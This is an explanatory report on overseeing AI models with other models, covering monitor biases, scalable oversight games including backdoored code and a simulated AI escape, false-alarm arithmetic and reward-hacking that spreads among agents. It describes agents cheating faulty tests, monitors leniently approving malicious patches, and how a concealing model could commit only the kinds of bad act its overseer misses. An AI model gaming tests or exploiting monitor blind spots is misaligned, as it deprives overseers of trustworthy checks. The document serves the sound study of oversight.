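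Newer models may be less biased judges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and neither judge consistently favoured its own family. Two judges on one task are weak evidence, but another well-known bias has also faded. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the order in which answers appear barely affects the language models used as judges in 2026.

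Models also judge their own recent actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk. The models were often more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions. The bias was strongest for actions the model had actually just taken, and weak or absent for actions by people or other models. Opening a new conversation therefore removes much of the problem, even if the same model does the checking. This is a reason to keep the overseer out of the leader's conversation, but not to choose one from another lineage.

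A high score also doesn't show that a model will be a good overseer. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B multiple-choice questions containing a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people chose a certain answer. A second model, the auditor, then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions for each kind of cue.

| Auditor | Majority cue: alone | Majority cue: as auditor | User's opinion: alone | User's opinion: as auditor |
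|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 71.5% |
| No auditor (Qwen2.5-72B) | 83.0% | – | 65.5% | – |

Working alone, Kimi K2.5 resisted the majority cue best, but as an auditor it cut Qwen's accuracy by more than half. GPT-4o was the best auditor for that cue, but when the cue was the user's opinion, using it was slightly worse than using no auditor. Wang and colleagues conclude that an auditor from another family is better, but in their same-family test a small Qwen model answered first, so the two setups differed in more than lineage. Their results better support testing an overseer on the job it will do.

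### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

Differences between models can also help when a weaker model supervises a stronger one's training. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Goel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open-weight models on 15 tasks. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

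Some of this gain came from knowledge that only the weaker model had. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the weaker model got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on the correct labels. A strong model trained instead on the weaker model's labels answered 42% of these correctly. However, the weaker models, though smaller, had already been trained on each task, and on average they were about four points more accurate than the strong models were at the start.

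Later work does not settle whether lineage matters here. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes a better way to produce training examples with a weak model, but it pairs each weak model with a strong one from the same family, either Qwen or Llama.

### How many shared faults it takes to favour the outsider

Suppose an overseer from the leader's lineage catches 90% of the faults it does not share with the leader and none of those it does. A weaker overseer from another lineage catches 60% of all faults. If s is the share of the leader's faults that its relative also has, the relative catches 0.9(1 − s) of the total. The outsider catches more when

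0.9(1 − s) < 0.6, or s > 1/3

A relative that shares a fifth of the leader's faults catches 72% of them and is a better overseer than the outsider, but one that shares half catches 45% and is worse. The threshold also depends on how many faults the outsider catches. An outsider that catches 80% is better when the relative shares more than a ninth of the leader's faults, while one that catches only 30% is better only when the relative shares more than two thirds.

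The example favors the outsider because it ignores faults common to every lineage. If the outsider also has half of the faults that the relative shares, and misses all of those, the threshold rises from a third to a half. If it has all of them and misses them all, the relative is always better. For ordinary errors, the difference between lineages may be small, since Chen found error correlations nearly as high across developers as within them, but nobody has a comparable figure for deception.

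A user who can afford both overseers can use both. At the threshold, where one third of faults are shared, each overseer alone catches 60% of all faults. If they miss unshared faults independently, together they catch 96% of those. The outsider also catches 60% of the shared faults, which brings the combined total to 84% of all faults. However, the user also gets false alarms from both.

### Oversight success as the capability gap widens

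In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight worsens when the overseer is weaker. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games out of 11. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so they rated each model separately for evading and for overseeing in each game, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings.

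The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the model under oversight is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

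Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Oversight mostly fails in all four games at this gap, even though the estimates assume that the overseers use the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

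Narrowing the ability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees helps more in some games than in others. In Mafia, greater ability improved detection more than deception, but in Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more. These results come from games, however, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues also compared models by ability, not lineage, so their results show how much a weaker overseer hurts oversight but not whether using one from a different lineage helps.

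A model may be able to check work it could not do itself. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of a set of mathematics problems but judged other models' solutions with a balanced accuracy of 79% to 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong solutions a monitor flags and the share of right ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On graduate-level science questions, Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy was only 54% to 57%. Llama-3.2-1B solved nearly as many of the mathematics problems as Phi-3-Mini but was no better than chance at checking solutions, which is another reason to test overseers directly.

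### Giving a weak judge more to work with

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to help weak judges by changing how stronger models argue. They used 620 difficult questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one was right. Instead of each defending its first answer, as in an ordinary debate, the two models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer.

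The weak judges alone were right on only 20% of the questions. Their accuracy rose to 49% after a debate and 62% after the new method, but following the better of the two stronger models would have given 65%. The judges also contributed very little. The stronger models nearly always reached agreement, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the stronger models are honest. If one of them persuaded the other of something false, a judge this compliant would almost certainly accept it.

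*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces how much the weak judge has to decide. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. A language model turns these requirements into formal rules and extracts simple facts from the record, such as the total cost and the two dates. A theorem-proving program then applies the rules to these facts. If the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel stay starts on 15 March, the trip fails the check, however convincingly the agent describes it.

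Zhou and colleagues tested whether a smaller model can oversee a larger one, using agents that sometimes invented results instead of admitting failure. A judge with 7 billion parameters was right more than 90% of the time about agents with 72 billion. Most of the remaining errors arose when the language model turned a request into rules or extracted facts from the record. Ordinary AI judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62% to 71% about the largest.

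The judges and agents in this test were all Qwen models, so the test gives no evidence about other lineages. The correct labels came from a majority vote among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a deception that fooled two of the three would have counted as honest. Still, like a simple verified channel, the program that applies the rules does not become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.

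### A vote, a veto or an alarm

How much harm a weak overseer can do depends on the power it has. With an equal vote, it can help replace the stronger model's answer with a worse one. With a veto, it can block the stronger model's action but cannot choose another. With an alarm, it can only call for an investigation, so it cannot overrule the stronger model when that model is right, though false alarms take up the time of the people or systems that investigate them.

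Investigating false alarms can take a lot of work when bad actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and the overseer flags 60% of bad actions and 2% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 60 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. Investigators then have to check about 34 alarms for each bad action they find, and the other 40 bad actions raise no alarm.

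If the same overseer had a veto, it would block 33 acceptable actions for every bad one. The veto is worth having only if a bad action does more than 33 times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one. That may well be true of an irreversible payment, but not of a spelling mistake in a report.

Requiring two overseers to agree before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 36 of the 100 bad acts and only 40 of the acceptable ones, so nearly half of the alarms are real. But if one overseer also raises half of the other's false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 3.5% of alarms are real. Different overseers may well make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compares language models with typed decision models, another kind of AI judge. Prompts that changed one kind's verdict tended to change the other's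 too, with a correlation of 0.95.

Real overseers may also have false alarm rates far above 2%. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors checked another model's reasoning step by step for errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash raised a false alarm on 82% of sound pieces of reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 on 3%. A monitor that flags most sound reasoning is no use for deciding what to investigate. Frequent checks add to the problem. If mistakes are independent, a monitor with a 2% chance of a false alarm at each step has a 33% chance of raising at least one in 20 steps.

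Who investigates the alarms also matters, because another model from the leader's lineage may share the leader's fault and dismiss a real alarm. A person, or an exact check such as a test run outside the leader's control, does not have this weakness, but either may be too slow or too narrow for 2,000 alarms.

### Honest errors and concealed ones

Most of these detection rates come from honest errors or from bad acts that researchers requested, so they may not hold for a model that conceals what it does. Such a model can choose what to do and when, and it can avoid situations in which the overseer is likely to notice. Honest errors, by contrast, occur wherever a model is weak, whether or not the overseer can see them.

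Suppose an overseer catches 95% of one kind of bad act and 25% of another. If the two are equally common, it catches 60% on average. An overseen model that has learned this difference could commit only the second kind, and the detection rate would fall to 25%. If 1 in 1,000 acts is bad and the overseer wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, only about 1% of its alarms would then be real. A more capable model is probably better at predicting what a weaker overseer will miss, so the capability gap does more harm when the model is hiding its bad acts. The field of AI control studies safeguards against models that deliberately evade oversight.

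Detection rates vary even among errors that involve no deliberate deception. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy on law school admission test questions was 65% for errors planted by researchers and 83% for errors models made naturally. On mathematics, OLMo-3-7B scored 85% on planted errors and 70% on natural ones. If the source of an error can change accuracy by 15 points or more in either direction, a test on planted errors is a poor guide to how well an overseer will detect deliberate deception.

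Testers can also overestimate an overseer by using the wrong examples. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. If a model will monitor its own actions, such a test makes it look better than it will be in use, because the test leaves out its own actions, which it judges most leniently.

### Whether cheating spreads between lineages

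A model that works alongside the leading model may also pick up its bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told to report the fault and not to cheat, for example by writing a program that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it expects.

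Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Once a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw this also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Detecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". When an honest agent warned about a cheat that the system had already accepted, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat as accepted. An overseer's warning is therefore most useful before the leader's work enters a record that other models can read.

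The reviewer in this experiment was the same model as the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna. It rejected nearly every cheat, although the agents often cheated. This weakens the case for an outsider, because it shows that a model can recognise a fault that it also has. In the earlier example, a same-lineage overseer that caught at least 60% of the shared faults would never do worse than the outsider. But the cheats in this experiment were visible in the code, and the reviewer might have done worse with a fault that was harder to see.

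None of the live teams mixed lineages. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the others tested one model at a time. A cheat marked as accepted made other OpenAI models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating could probably spread between some lineages in a mixed team while others resisted it, but Vaid did not test this.

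### Insurance against a misaligned leader

Test scores largely show which model is most capable, but no comparable ranking shows which is most trustworthy. Although Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect record, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Which developer's model is more trustworthy may depend on the version, the task or the instructions.

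This uncertainty can justify a vote that lowers accuracy. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate leader and two 80% accurate trailing models with correlated errors, equal votes add about 310 errors per 10,000 decisions. The user accepts these extra errors as protection in case the leader is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users would reject. The errors occur whether or not the leader is misaligned.

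Suppose a misaligned leader would choose a harmful action in 1 decision out of 100, and each such action does as much damage as 100 ordinary errors. The trailing models are both right on 71% of questions. If they judge harmful actions equally well, they stop 71 of the 100 harmful actions in 10,000 decisions, which prevents as much damage as avoiding 7,100 ordinary errors. The vote then does more good than harm on average if the chance that the leader is misaligned is above about 4%. If the leader concealed its actions so well that the others stopped only 20, that chance would have to be above about 15%.

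The trailing models may be misaligned too. If each of the three lineages independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two are misaligned is 0.7%. But suppose half of each lineage's 5% comes from a single cause that would affect all three. The chance of a misaligned majority is then 2.7%, so voting removes less than half of the risk of relying on the leader alone. As in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels, adding more members cannot reduce the risk below the 2.5% that comes from the shared cause.

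A shared cause could arise because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on the output of one another's models. They also reward models for work that human evaluators like, which could teach every lineage to hide its failures. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers make more similar mistakes, although their tests measured knowledge and reasoning, not aims. Vaid's experiments suggest that misconduct is partly shared, since accepted cheats influenced models from three developers but not the one Anthropic model tested.

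An alarm can provide similar protection, but it requires investigations instead of reducing accuracy. It is also less vulnerable to a fault in one trailing lineage, because either trailing model can raise an alarm alone, while in a vote of three both have to oppose a misaligned leader. If each has a 30% chance of sharing the leader's misalignment, independently of the other, there is a 49% chance that both are free of it and a 91% chance that at least one is. If either both share it or neither does, both chances are 70%, and the second trailing lineage adds no protection against that fault.
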